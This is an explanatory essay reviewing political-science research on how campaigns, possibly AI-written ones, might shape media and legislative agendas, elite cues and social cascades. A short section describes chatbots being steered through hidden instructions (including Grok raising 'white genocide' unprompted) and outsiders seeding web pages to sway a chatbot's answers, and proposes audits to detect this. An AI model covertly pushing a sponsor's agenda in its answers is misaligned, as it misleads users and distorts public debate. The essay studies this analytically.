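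Members of Congress followed their own party's supporters most closely. If Democratic supporters' attention to an issue rises by 10 percentage points for one day, the model predicts that Democratic members' attention will rise by a total of about 3 points over 15 days. For the same rise among the general public, it predicts about 2 points. If the rise is permanent, the figures are 7 and 4.5 points.

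Members of Congress seemed to influence their supporters less than their supporters influenced them. When members of Congress increase their attention to an issue by 10 points, the model predicts an increase of only about 1 point among Republican supporters. However, politicians pay more attention to political issues than the public does, so they are more likely to make increases that large.

As Barberá and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't prove that one group's attention caused another's, because one can predict the other without causing it. Suppose the Supreme Court issues a ruling on Monday morning. Party activists tweet about it at once, while members of Congress wait for their staff to draft a statement and tweet on Tuesday. In the model, the activists could appear to lead the members, even if both were responding to the court.

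The model includes media organisations partly to deal with this problem. That helps when the press covers an event promptly, but activists and politicians can respond to things the press ignores. Tweeting about an issue also takes far less effort than legislating on it.

If the pattern does reflect influence, members of Congress would pay more attention to a campaign that seemed to come from their own supporters than to one that seemed to come from the general public. An AI campaign could imitate either group.

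### From attention to policy

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The US ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received US relief.

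*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this was a general pattern, using 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both more coverage and more relief, so comparing disasters with and without coverage would exaggerate the effect of the news. The study instead used the Olympic Games as a natural experiment, because they fill time on the evening news but are unrelated to how severe a disaster is. It also measured how many minutes news broadcasts spent on their top three stories, as an indicator of how much other news there was.

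Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These are large differences, since only about 10% of all disasters got coverage and about 20% got relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

News coverage probably affects relief much more for some disasters than for others. Some catastrophes get relief whether or not they are covered, and many small disasters get none either way. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average, but by 68 points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 117 points, which extends past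 the maximum possible effect of 100.

The result was similar without the four most politically contentious Olympics, which is some evidence against another explanation, that the Games distracted officials from foreign disasters. Unusually quiet news periods also seemed to increase relief, and there is no obvious reason a slow news day would make an ambassador more generous except through coverage of the disaster.

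This is a policy effect, and it did not require anyone to change their view of foreign aid. But decisions about disaster relief, like those about tax reminders in Brazil, were unusually easy to influence. An ambassador could declare a disaster without a vote, and for most of the period the declaration initially released no more than $25,000.

The press still gives some disasters far more attention than others. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million news articles published since 2016 and found that earthquakes and wildfires got more coverage abroad than floods and droughts.

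Regular political coverage may affect a wider range of decisions. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg used changes in congressional district boundaries, which left some districts fitting newspaper markets better than others. They found that newspapers covered politics less where the fit was poor, and that this affected voters' knowledge, politicians' behavior and policy.

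Attention can also hurt the cause that attracts it. Omar Wasow's 2020 study examined Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Nonviolent protests tended to lead to more discussion of civil rights in front-page headlines and speeches in Congress, and violent ones to more discussion of riots.

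Wasow used the same approach as the study of the Tea Party rallies, comparing counties with different amounts of rain in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. Estimated this way, nearby violent protests lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Simpler comparisons of the same protests gave 1.6 to 1.8 points. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of simulations of the 1968 election without those protests. That figure doesn't reflect the full uncertainty, because the simulations set the Democrats' loss from the protests at about 2 points in each affected county.

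Wasow had no county-level measure of news coverage, so the study can't show how much of the effect on votes came through the press. The findings may also be a poor guide to protests today. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Ryan Enos points out that racial politics have changed and that the riots of the 1960s were much more destructive than recent ones.

### AI-written text in newspapers and parliaments

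AI makes articles easier to produce, but getting people to pay attention to them is still hard. An evening news broadcast still lasts half an hour, and a legislature can hold only so many debates. If every campaign produces ten times as much material, most of it will go unread. The spread of AI-written text is therefore not evidence that it has changed what the press or politicians discuss.

AI-generated text has spread in American newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) analysed 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. An independent test found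 that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human-written texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 articles in a sample this size, and it flagged roughly 17,000.

Most of this text probably has little to do with persuasion. The detector flagged 28% of weather articles but about 5% of those on crime and justice. Opinion articles are more relevant, because organisations and politicians use them to promote causes. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles. Some of the flagged opinion pieces appeared under the names of senators, governors and chief executives.

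A senator who publishes an AI-written newspaper article about farm subsidies might otherwise have published a similar one by an aide, in which case AI did not affect the newspaper's agenda. To show that it did, researchers would need evidence that the newspaper covered farm subsidies more than it would have otherwise, or that other newspapers took up the subject.

Small newspapers may be the easiest way for a campaign to get AI-written stories into print. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. A sponsor could offer free, ready-made stories to editors with few reporters. The experiments by King and colleagues suggest that stories in small outlets can start a wider discussion, although those outlets chose their own subjects and promoted the stories to their readers.

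Parliaments publish AI-written text too. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pre-ChatGPT texts and AI-generated versions of them. They applied it to written statements in the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish Parliament, and found that undisclosed AI use rose steadily in both from 2022 onwards.

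A Swedish motion is a proposal from a member of parliament, so an increase in motions would be closer to a change in the agenda than an increase in AI-written sentences would be. The researchers' data contain about 4,300 motions per session from 2014 to 2021 and about 5,700 per session since then. AI may have contributed by making motions easier to write, but the later period began more than a year before ChatGPT, and elections or new parties could also change the number. Even if AI increased the number, members may have written more motions on subjects they already cared about.

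The study's method also assumes that a member gives the AI a short summary of what the text should say, which means the member has already chosen the subject. AI is more likely to influence the agenda when a member asks it for ideas, but a detector can't tell from the finished motion which way the member used it.

Researchers often use posts and videos to measure public attention, but this measure can mislead. In 2015, thousands of extra Twitter posts about an issue were reasonable evidence that people were discussing it. Now a sponsor can use software to write that many posts and publish them from its own accounts. A fake video may also attract coverage that is mostly about the fake. If reporters spend a week on how someone made a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe from a developer, their stories may do little to put planning reform on the council's agenda.

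### Influencing chatbots' political answers

A chatbot can affect which issues people think about even when its answers are true. If a councillor's aide asks it for the city's five most urgent problems, the answer may influence what the aide looks into and what the councillor raises at the next meeting.

The company that runs a chatbot can influence its answers through training or hidden instructions. In 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot did so more discreetly with universal basic income. The experiment found little effect on people's opinions of the policy, but opinions are the wrong measure of agenda-setting. It would be better to ask users afterwards to name the country's most important problems, as McCombs and Shaw did, and compare their answers with a control group's.

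Outsiders can also try to influence a chatbot's answers by publishing web pages for it to find. This should be easier on obscure subjects. If a search for a proposed county landfill finds 12 pages and the waste company publishes 20 more, the company has written 63% of the pages. On a subject with 10,000 existing pages, the same 20 would make up only 0.2%. These percentages don't translate directly into influence, because search engines rank some pages above others and a chatbot may rely on only a few. Still, a campaign would probably get more for its money on a local planning decision than on abortion.

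Auditors could also detect such an effort by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions about the landfill and about other subjects. The answers on other subjects would help them tell whether a change came from the developer updating the model. A change in the landfill answers would still be evidence only that the company's material had spread. To show an effect on the agenda, researchers would need to find that the material led reporters or councillors to raise the landfill more often.

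### Testing whether an AI campaign changes an agenda

The coin-toss method could be adapted to AI-generated campaigns. An advocacy coalition could prepare campaigns on many minor subjects, such as hearing tests in schools or the safety of old bridges. For each subject, researchers would choose two similar periods and toss a coin to decide when the campaign runs. The coalition should use its own name and make only true claims.

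The researchers would then count what happened at each stage:

| What to count | What an increase would show |
|---|---|
| The campaign's own articles, posts and videos | The coalition published them |
| Stories by journalists outside the campaign | The press took up the subject |
| Questions and speeches by legislators | Politicians discussed it |
| Bills introduced and hearings held | The legislature began to act on it |
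| Laws, rules and budgets | The campaign had a policy effect |

Researchers should keep the first row separate from the others. If they counted every article on school hearing tests, including the coalition's own, a campaign that everybody ignored would still seem to have changed the agenda.

The length of the periods should depend on the outcome being measured. News coverage can respond within days, so adjacent weeks may be enough. Legislators may take a month to ask a question and much longer to introduce a bill. For bills, a coin flip could decide whether a campaign runs in this legislative session or the next. The researchers should count bills only until the second session begins, because a campaign run in the first session could still lead to bills in the second.

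To isolate the effect of using AI, the study would also need campaigns written by people, with the same budget as the AI campaigns.

The number of subjects required depends on what the researchers count. If questions arrive independently, the earlier formula for the number needed in each group becomes roughly

n = 7.84 × (m₁ + m₂) / (m₂ − m₁)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the average numbers of questions per subject in the two groups. Suppose legislators ask an average of two questions about a subject without a campaign and three with one. The study then needs about 40 subjects per group. If human-written campaigns produce 3 questions and AI-written ones 3.5, it needs about 200 per group to tell them apart. Bills are rarer. To detect an increase from 5% to 10% in the share of subjects on which someone introduces a bill, it needs about 430 per group. Using the same subjects in both periods could reduce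 these numbers, but questions tend to come in bursts, which would increase them.

Hundreds of campaigns in a single legislature would compete for its time, so researchers would have to spread them across many legislatures. Even then, a campaign could take attention from other subjects. Suppose legislators normally ask 10 questions about bridges and 10 about hearing tests. A campaign raises the number about bridges to 14, and because time is short, the number about hearing tests falls to 9. Comparing the two subjects would give an effect of five questions, when the campaign added only four about bridges. Researchers could reduce this error by comparing bridges with many other subjects, each of which would lose only a little attention.

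## Do politicians' positions pass a campaign's influence on to voters and colleagues?

A politician who takes up an issue usually takes a side, and supporters and colleagues may use that position as a guide to their own. Because of these elite cues, a campaign might gain more from winning over one politician than from persuading thousands of voters. Suppose a party has a million voters, and its leader's endorsement of a policy raises their support for it by 15 percentage points, about the shift researchers found after Danish parties reversed their positions on two welfare policies. The endorsement would create 150,000 new supporters. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, openly persuasive conversations raised support by 21 points, so a campaign would need about 714,000 such conversations to match that. Even a 1% chance of winning over the leader would, on average, add as many supporters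 as about 7,100 conversations.

A campaign can influence voters and colleagues through a politician only if it changes the politician's position and other people then follow. There is fairly good evidence that voters follow politicians and weaker evidence that legislators follow each other. There is very little evidence that an AI campaign has changed a prominent politician's position.

### Following a leader or choosing one

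Voters tend to agree with the politicians they support, but that may be because they choose politicians they already agree with. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz examined this problem in *Follow the Leader?* (2012).

Suppose 500 of a town's 1,000 voters support the mayor, and half of the mayor's supporters and half of everyone else favour a ban on petrol leaf blowers. The mayor endorses the ban. Three months later, a survey finds that 70% of the mayor's supporters favour it, compared with 30% of other voters. This could have happened in either of two ways:

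- **Voters followed the mayor.** 100 supporters came round to the ban, and 100 of the mayor's opponents turned against it.
- **Voters chose the mayor.** 100 people who favoured the ban became supporters of the mayor, and 100 supporters who disliked it left.

A mayor's endorsement of a ban can attract the mayor's supporters and repel opponents, leaving half the town in favour, just as if no one had changed their mind. Researchers can tell these two cases apart by interviewing the same people before and after the endorsement. Even if overall opinion is unchanged, the endorsement might sway a council member who needs the votes of the mayor's supporters.

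Repeated interviews with voters don't show why they adopted a politician's position. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, give the example of the debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford, after which viewers tended to adopt their favoured candidate's position on unemployment insurance. They may have trusted the candidate's judgement, or the candidate's arguments may have persuaded them. If trust is enough, a campaign only needs to win over the politician, but otherwise it also needs arguments that persuade voters.

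### Letters from eight state legislators

Broockman and Butler tested this with eight Democratic legislators from one Midwestern state, who agreed to randomize what they told their constituents. The researchers chose positions likely to be unpopular in each legislator's district, on issues such as the minimum wage, marijuana and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. They surveyed voters by phone, and letters then went only to people who didn't already share the legislator's position. A week after the letters arrived, the researchers surveyed voters' opinions again, without mentioning the letters until the end.

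In the first experiment, in 2013, one legislator sent letters to a random half of 1,146 voters. Those assigned a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on the issue it discussed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 12.4 points.

In the second, the other seven legislators sent every voter a letter that took no position, stated a position with hardly any justification, or argued for that position at length. The brief version raised agreement by 4.5 points and lowered disagreement by 7.1, though only the fall in disagreement was statistically significant. The long version had smaller estimated effects, of 3.2 and 3.5 points, and neither was significant. The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that arguments helped.

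The study also combines these answers into a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), with undecided voters at 0.5. It reports that the brief letter moved voters by 0.039, but the changes in agreement and disagreement imply 0.058. The second experiment's other estimates on this scale are also a third too small, which suggests a scaling error. The corrected figure is close to the 0.063 from the first experiment.

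Some voters received a letter in which their legislator took a position they had disagreed with. They rated the legislator no worse than similar voters whose letter took no position. The researchers could rule out a drop in ratings of more than about 3 points on a 100-point scale. If this is typical, a politician won over by a campaign risks little by announcing that position.

These effects are smaller than those of the chatbot conversations described earlier, but a letter takes less of a voter's time. The two experiments suggest that if a legislator wrote to 10,000 constituents who didn't share the legislator's position, around 450 to 650 more of them would agree with it a week later. Nobody knows how many would still agree after a month. Only 33% of the people in the first experiment and 41% in the second completed the later survey, and they tended to be older or more politically engaged.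 The legislators were volunteers, and their letters didn't mention their party.

Few constituents knew much about these legislators. According to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014), Butler expected larger effects for a president or a member of Congress. That is plausible, but voters already know where a president stands on many issues, and a famous politician's opponents may react against the cue.

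### When leaders change sides

Most politicians take predictable positions, which makes it hard to tell whether their supporters follow the politician or a shared ideology. Donald Trump has taken both conservative and liberal positions on some issues, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used his real statements in a survey experiment. A Republican whose policy views come from conservative principles should not become more liberal on a policy after learning that Trump supports the liberal side.

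Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow Trump's cue, whichever position he took. This would make the leader's position more valuable to a campaign than an argument tailored to conservative values. But a survey experiment shows people the cue directly, and some respondents may have answered out of loyalty to Trump without changing their view of the policy.

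Real reversals by political parties are better evidence, but they are rare and researchers usually hear of them too late to survey voters beforehand. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) began interviewing a panel of Danish voters in 2010, after the financial crisis, in the hope that parties would make dramatic changes to welfare policy. By the end of the fifth round of interviews in 2011, major parties had unexpectedly announced plans to halve a widely used unemployment insurance programme and abolish a popular early retirement scheme. The prime minister's Liberal Party was one of those that changed position, according to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*.

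On both issues, opinion among the parties' voters moved about 15 percentage points towards the new position, compared with similar voters whose party had kept its position. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them. In one case, the interviews before and after the announcement were less than two months apart, which left little time for other events to change people's minds.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Some of the 15-point gap could also come from other parties' voters moving in the opposite direction. Leaders are more likely to reverse position and announce cuts when they think supporters are ready to accept them, so 15 points may be more than a leader could achieve on an issue that a campaign chose. The parties also argued for the cuts, so the result doesn't separate trust from persuasion the way the legislators' letters did.

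Voters don't follow their party on every issue. In *Party over Pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard found that party cues moved opinion at least as much as in earlier research, even on a policy with major personal consequences, but did not lead people to go against their own interests. In *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?*, Slothuus found that a party can sway its supporters by changing how it describes an issue, although even strong supporters don't accept the party line uncritically. A campaign that won over a party leader might therefore win over many of the party's supporters to a change in foreign aid, but fewer to a cut in their own pensions.

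### Legislators who copy each other

In 1971, the Texas House of Representatives unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, explains that Tom Moore, who proposed the resolution, meant it as a prank on colleagues and withdrew it after the vote. Such tributes have little practical effect, but legislators also often vote on serious bills that they have had no time to study, and they may then take cues from a colleague they trust.

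Colleagues who vote alike often agreed in the first place, so researchers face the same problem as with voters and leaders. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* addressed it with two experiments in a state legislature, which randomised which legislators a staff member briefed on each bill. All 32 bills concerned military veterans. Most legislators shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. On any bill, the staff member might brief a legislator, the legislator's officemate, both or neither. Zelizer could then check who added their name to the bill as a cosponsor.

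The spillover is the increase in a legislator's likelihood of cosponsoring a bill when only their officemate received the briefing. If there is an increase, the information or the officemate's position must have spread.

Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, puts the spillover at 80% of the direct effect: for every ten legislators a briefing wins over, eight officemates come round as well. One version of the analysis, in the study's supplementary materials (2018), gives these estimates:

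| Who received the briefing | Increase in cosponsorship, both experiments | Increase, first experiment only |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator | 5.3 points | 4.3 points |
| The officemate | 3.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Both | 12.1 points | 10.5 points |

Briefing both officemates has a larger effect than the two separate effects combined, so a colleague's support seems to reinforce a briefing. The timing also suggests that legislators watch what their officemates do. The staff member gave the briefings in weeks five to eight of a session of about 14 weeks. Briefed legislators began cosponsoring more in week eight or nine, but their officemates did not follow until week ten or even twelve.

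A campaign might do best to approach a legislator whose colleagues consider them an expert. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes research by Christian Fong which found that when members of Congress joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies voted with them more often on that committee's subjects.

### How fragile the spillover estimates are

Zelizer's figure of eight officemates for every ten legislators is very uncertain. The 3.6-point spillover in the table has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 6.9 points, and the first experiment alone found no spillover. In the second, the estimate fell from 18 points to 6.4 after controlling for differences between bills and legislators. Random assignment should make such controls unimportant on average, so the large change suggests that, by chance, the officemates of briefed legislators were already inclined to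 cosponsor more, or that the bills concerned were more popular. The smaller estimate adjusts for these differences and is therefore more credible.

These spillovers probably had little effect on which bills became law. Many of the bills never came to a vote, and nearly all of those that did passed unanimously. Veterans' affairs are popular with both parties, so a legislator risks little by copying a friend. Copying an officemate on abortion or taxes could be politically risky.

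The second experiment also included briefings from an outside advocate, which are closer to what a campaign could offer. They raised cosponsorship by only 0.7 points with controls and 1.4 without. These estimates are imprecise but consistent with the four lobbying experiments by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, which found no effect. A campaign may have to persuade a trusted staff member or colleague before cues can help it.

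Researchers must also decide in advance who might influence whom, because the wrong choice can hide a real spillover or produce a false one. Zelizer linked legislators who shared an office in the main analysis, and also tried linking those who shared a desk on the chamber floor, represented neighbouring districts or had similar voting records.

*Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2014) reanalyzes the New Mexico experiment, in which Butler and Nickerson sent legislators the results of a survey of their own constituents, to allow for information spreading between legislators. Coppock assumed that information spreads more between legislators with similar ideologies, so he scored each legislator's exposure by how many like-minded colleagues had received results. He then tried many pairs of values for the direct effect of receiving results and the indirect effect of colleagues receiving them. For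 each pair, he removed the supposed effects from the votes and checked whether the remaining differences looked like chance. The best-fitting pair implied that the total effect of the survey results was about twice as large as the original study had reported.

Three other researchers tried to reproduce the analysis and found a coding error that treated all legislators as equally similar to each other. When Coppock corrected it, the estimated indirect effect on votes for the bill shrank from −0.225 to −0.150, where −1 would be the largest possible fall. The confidence interval widened from [−0.325, −0.025] to [−0.325, 0.200], which includes zero, so Coppock withdrew the conclusion that information had spread. The corrected interval also does not rule out a large spillover, because the experiment was too small to measure one.

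### Politicians who repeat AI-generated material

The experiments on letters and briefings start with a politician who already holds a position or a staff member whom legislators trust. An AI campaign must first influence such a person. Since 2024, politicians have repeatedly shared AI-generated material, but in the best-known cases there is little evidence that it changed their positions.

In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl with a puppy in a boat spread online as a symbol of the government's failure to help. Senator Mike Lee of Utah shared it and later deleted it. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept her post up after learning the picture was fake, because she felt it represented people's real suffering. Both politicians passed the picture on to a larger audience, but the case doesn't show that either changed their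 mind about the government's response, or that the response changed.

AI-generated evidence of public support can also backfire. In August 2024, Trump posted several images, some of them AI-generated, suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. The following month, Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and said the false endorsement had persuaded her to be open about how she would vote. Within a day, her post had sent about 400,000 people to a government website about registering and voting. Swift had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020 and might have endorsed Harris anyway. If the images prompted or hastened her endorsement, their main effect may have been to mobilise voters for the other side. However, the people who visited the website did not necessarily vote, and Harris lost.

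A case in Alaska came closer to an official decision. The *Alaska Beacon* reported in 2024 that the state's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had used AI to help draft a resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools. The draft cited studies that did not exist. Bishop said she had sent the state education board corrected citations before it voted, but the newspaper found false ones in the version that she said the board adopted. The false citations thus reached the board, but showing that they affected its decision would require evidence that members relied on them and would otherwise have voted differently. The board might well have backed restrictions without any citations, since several other states were restricting phones in schools at the time.

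Politicians may also repeat a campaign's claims about public support without knowing where the support came from. Some members of the Southern California air-quality board may have done this when they cited concerned citizens.

### Leaders who already agreed

Many politicians who share AI-generated material use it to promote views they already hold. In May 2025, a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on childhood disease. The news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited did not exist, and other reporters found traces of AI use in the references. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. Kennedy had been making similar arguments about food, chemicals and medicines for years, so AI probably supplied references for conclusions he had already reached.

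Counting the politicians who share a campaign's material can greatly exaggerate its influence on them. Suppose 100 legislators share an AI-generated video about shoplifting, and 95 of them had already called for longer sentences. At most five could have adopted that position because of the video, and some of those five may have adopted it anyway. The video might have led some of the other 95 to give the issue more time, but a count of shares wouldn't show whether it did.

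AI material could still make a politician more persuasive to voters. Testing this means comparing how voters respond to the politician's message with and without the material. In the experiment with seven legislators, adding long arguments to a bare statement of the legislator's position had no detectable effect, which suggests that a fake picture or an invented study might not add much either. A striking picture might instead help the message reach more people, but the experiment could not test that because the researchers chose who received the letters.

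## When do small effects on individuals add up to large political ones?

A small effect on individuals can have large political consequences if people take cues from each other as well as from politicians. For example, one person might sign a petition, two friends notice and sign too, and then their friends do the same. In a cascade like this, each person's action makes the next person's more likely. Experiments have found similar social influence on music downloads, online comments and turnout, but none traced that influence from an AI campaign to a law. Most attempts to start a cascade will also probably fail.

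### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

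If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

The same logic applies to strikes, votes and petitions. If the second crowd were deciding whether to sign a petition, one fake signature would bring the visible total to two, and the other 99 people would then sign. In the first crowd, a fake signature would not produce any more real ones, because everyone would sign anyway. A survey of average opinion would not reveal this difference between the crowds.

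In general, let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r. If a share r has joined so far, the share at the next step is

r(next) = F(r)

and the process stops when F(r) equals r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people riot. When it is slightly higher, nearly all of them do.

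Real people are less exact about when they join in. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated the bell-curve crowd at that critical point. With fixed thresholds, a quarter of randomly drawn groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people could occasionally act too early or too late, all the groups reached full participation, because someone always joined when it would otherwise have stalled. If real crowds work this way, a campaign that supplies the missing participant may only hasten participation that would have happened anyway.

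In groups of ten, however, the outcome stayed unpredictable even with this randomness. Many councils and committees are about that size, so one early supporter might matter more there than in a large crowd. The model leaves out bargaining and party discipline, which also affect how council members vote.

### Copying whoever went first

People may also follow others because they assume the others know something they don't. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how this can lead a whole population to the wrong choice even if everyone reasons correctly.

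Suppose towns decide one after another whether to ban petrol leaf blowers. The ban is equally likely to be good for all of them or bad for all of them. Each town commissions a study that gives the right answer 70% of the time. A town can see earlier towns' decisions, but not their studies.

The first town follows its study. If it adopts the ban and the second town's study is also favourable, the second town adopts it too. If the second study is unfavourable, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second town chooses at random. If both towns adopt the ban, the third knows that the first study was favourable and that the second probably was. Together these outweigh a single unfavourable study, so the third town adopts the ban whatever the result of its own study, and so does every town after it. If the first two towns disagree, the third is in the same position as the first and follows its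 own study.

If each study is right with probability p, the chance that the towns eventually settle on the wrong choice is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With p = 0.7, this is about 25%. If 100 towns had pooled their studies instead, they would almost never have been wrong.

A campaign that faked the first two decisions could start the cascade every time, if the other towns believed it. Endorsements by residents or supposed experts are easier to fake than town laws, which are easy to check. Real early decisions can have similar effects. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found John Kerry's early victories in the 2004 Democratic primaries created momentum that helped him win later ones.

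These cascades are fragile because the hundredth town to adopt the ban adds no evidence to what the first two provided. One unfavourable public study, even if no more accurate than the towns' own, would make later towns rely on their own studies again. An opponent may therefore be able to stop a cascade with a little credible evidence, even if the campaign that started it was expensive.

### Opinions that people hide

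Some people follow a crowd to stay out of trouble. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models people who weigh the social rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of pretending to hold a view they don't. Those who dislike the government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look stronger can lead a few of them to speak up, which makes speaking up safer for others.

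Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, CIA analysts wrote in a study that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed.

The same process could change policy without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 60 of a party's 100 legislators privately oppose a farm subsidy but defend it in public because each thinks they are alone. A campaign makes opposition look common, a few legislators speak out, and the party drops the subsidy. A confidential survey would show 60% opposed both before and after the campaign.

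Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) combines copying and social pressure with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. The more people talk about a risk, the more plausible it seems and the harder it becomes to express doubt. The paper's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste.

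Love Canal, an old chemical dump, overflowed after heavy rain in 1976, and the local press reported residents' fears. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read the stories and began going door to door with a petition. The state declared a health emergency that August, while its governor was running for re-election, and soon agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980, a day after residents held two federal officials hostage, President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Polls found 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned dumps. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean them up.

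Kuran and Sunstein argue that the danger was greatly exaggerated, citing later studies that found no abnormal health trends among residents. Their judgement rests on research available in 1999. Contrary evidence had little effect at the time, even when the governor's own expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious harm in early 1980. Such evidence should have easily broken an information cascade. Social pressure may explain why it had so little effect, since doubters risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

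The Love Canal case comes closer to lawmaking than any of the models, but it doesn't show how much the cascade affected legislation. The Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the 1978 publicity, though Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to the law's passage. Without it, Congress might have passed a smaller law, a later one or none.

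### Songs, comments and turnout

Researchers can't rerun 1978 without Lois Gibbs, but they can run the same social process several times in parallel. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

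Showing listeners the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs became hits in different groups of listeners. Both effects were stronger in a repeat of the experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

The experiment is good evidence that social influence can make success partly arbitrary. But choosing a free song is very different from choosing a law, which has opponents and affects people who didn't choose it. The download counts were also real, so the experiment doesn't show what fake ones would do.

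Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested fake ratings on a website where people discuss news by giving randomly chosen comments a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for the comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A fake negative vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. This is direct evidence that a trivial false signal can grow, but also that people sometimes resist one. Voting on a comment takes one click and commits nobody to anything, so the result is only weak evidence about how legislators vote.

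Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) examined how large a determined minority must be to overturn an established habit. They formed ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people, who earned money by agreeing with one partner after another on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers insisted on a different one. This minority won over the group when it made up about a quarter of the members or more, and failed when it was smaller.

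A campaign would need about 333 fake accounts to make up a quarter of a forum with 1,000 real members, but only ten in a group with 30. The experiment probably makes such a campaign look more effective than it would be, because participants had no reason to prefer one name over another and lost money whenever they disagreed. A landlord who opposes rent control, by contrast, loses nothing by disagreeing with tenants and may lose a lot by giving in.

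In the largest of these experiments, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) worked with Facebook to show about 60 million users a reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. The reminder included pictures of friends who said they had voted. Small comparison groups saw either no reminder or one without the pictures. According to official voting records, users who saw the pictures were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no reminder. The reminder without pictures had no detectable effect.

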